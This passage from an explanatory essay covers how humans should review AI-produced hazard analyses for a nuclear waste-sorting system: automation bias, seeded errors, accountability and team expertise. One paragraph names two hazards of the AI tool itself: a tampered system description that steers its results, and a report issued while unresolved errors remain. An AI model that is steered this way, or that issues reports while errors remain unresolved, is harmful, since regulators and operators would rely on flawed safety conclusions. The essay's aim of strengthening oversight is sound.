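The order of work still matters, because a reviewer who starts from a finished list may not notice a missing hazard. Suppose an AI drafts the hazard list for the waste-sorting system and includes a dirty camera lens, poor lighting, a faulty gamma detector and items that the sorting system wrongly picks out. A reviewer could confirm that each entry is correct without noticing that the list leaves out items the system fails to pick out. An analyst who first traced the path of a single piece of waste through the plant would be more likely to notice the omission.

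Stein recommends that a qualified reviewer form a view before seeing the AI's when a conclusion matters to safety. Doing this for every conclusion would use up much of the time that AI saves, so Stein would reserve it for cases where an undetected error has serious consequences. Stein also recommends that reviewers do some work without AI and that one named person be responsible for each judgement. Stein cites an experiment in which people who felt personally accountable made fewer errors of both kinds, but being required to follow a procedure did not have the same effect.

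Regulators could measure the remaining risk by hiding known errors in the documents, as Stein also suggests. Even a small test could reveal a serious decline in a reviewer's detection rate. Suppose a reviewer normally finds 90% of such errors and receives 20 a year. By chance, the reviewer would find 15 or fewer in only about 4% of years, but if the detection rate had fallen to 70%, this would happen in about 76% of years.

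The tool also needs a safety analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies a standard hazard method to a language model that performs hazard analysis. The hazards include a tampered system description that steers the results and a report issued while the software still shows unresolved errors. A waste specialist would be unlikely to spot either, so somebody who understands the software has to sign off the tool before anyone relies on its output.

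### Can a team replace one person who knows both fields?

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) wants regulators as well as operators to combine AI expertise with in-depth knowledge of the application. Few people have both. In the 2023 trial, the nuclear industry was expected to bring in AI expertise from outside at first, but a newly hired data scientist will not know how nuclear waste behaves.

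Siddique argues that nobody is strongest in everything a safety analysis needs, including technical knowledge, familiarity with standards, experience of real failures, an understanding of the setting and good judgement of risk. Some engineers become strong in several of these over a long career, but an organisation cannot plan on finding one, so a team is the realistic choice for most projects.

Adding people does not necessarily help, however. Stein cites an experiment in which teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems that automation had failed to flag. The members of such a team may all look at the same screen and rely on each other to check it. A team whose members know different things should do better, but only if each member uses their knowledge independently.

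A safety argument can fail even when each specialist understands their own part, because they may misunderstand someone else's. An AI specialist might tell the waste team that the model finds 80% of items and that a gamma detector verifies the results. Both statements are true. But a waste specialist used to every item passing the detector could take "verifies" to mean that the detector catches the other 20%, when it checks only the items the model found.

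Someone therefore has to be responsible for the whole safety argument. The safety analyst is a natural choice, and needs to know enough about both AI and waste sorting to ask what happens to an item at every step. The AI specialist should spend time watching people sort waste, and the waste specialist should look through the images the model got wrong. Before they meet, each could write down how they think the system might fail, so that the most senior or confident person doesn't decide which failures are considered.

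For a simple system that does one task, a team that covers both fields can probably replace one person qualified in both. The team is a weaker substitute when decisions are urgent, because an operator who notices something odd overnight cannot convene it. That operator needs some knowledge of both fields, or at least a clear rule for stopping the system and an expert to call.

None of these works compares teams to individuals who hold both qualifications, so the choice still depends on judgement. Researchers could give both the same safety case with several gaps, including a detector that never receives the missed items, and record which gaps each finds.
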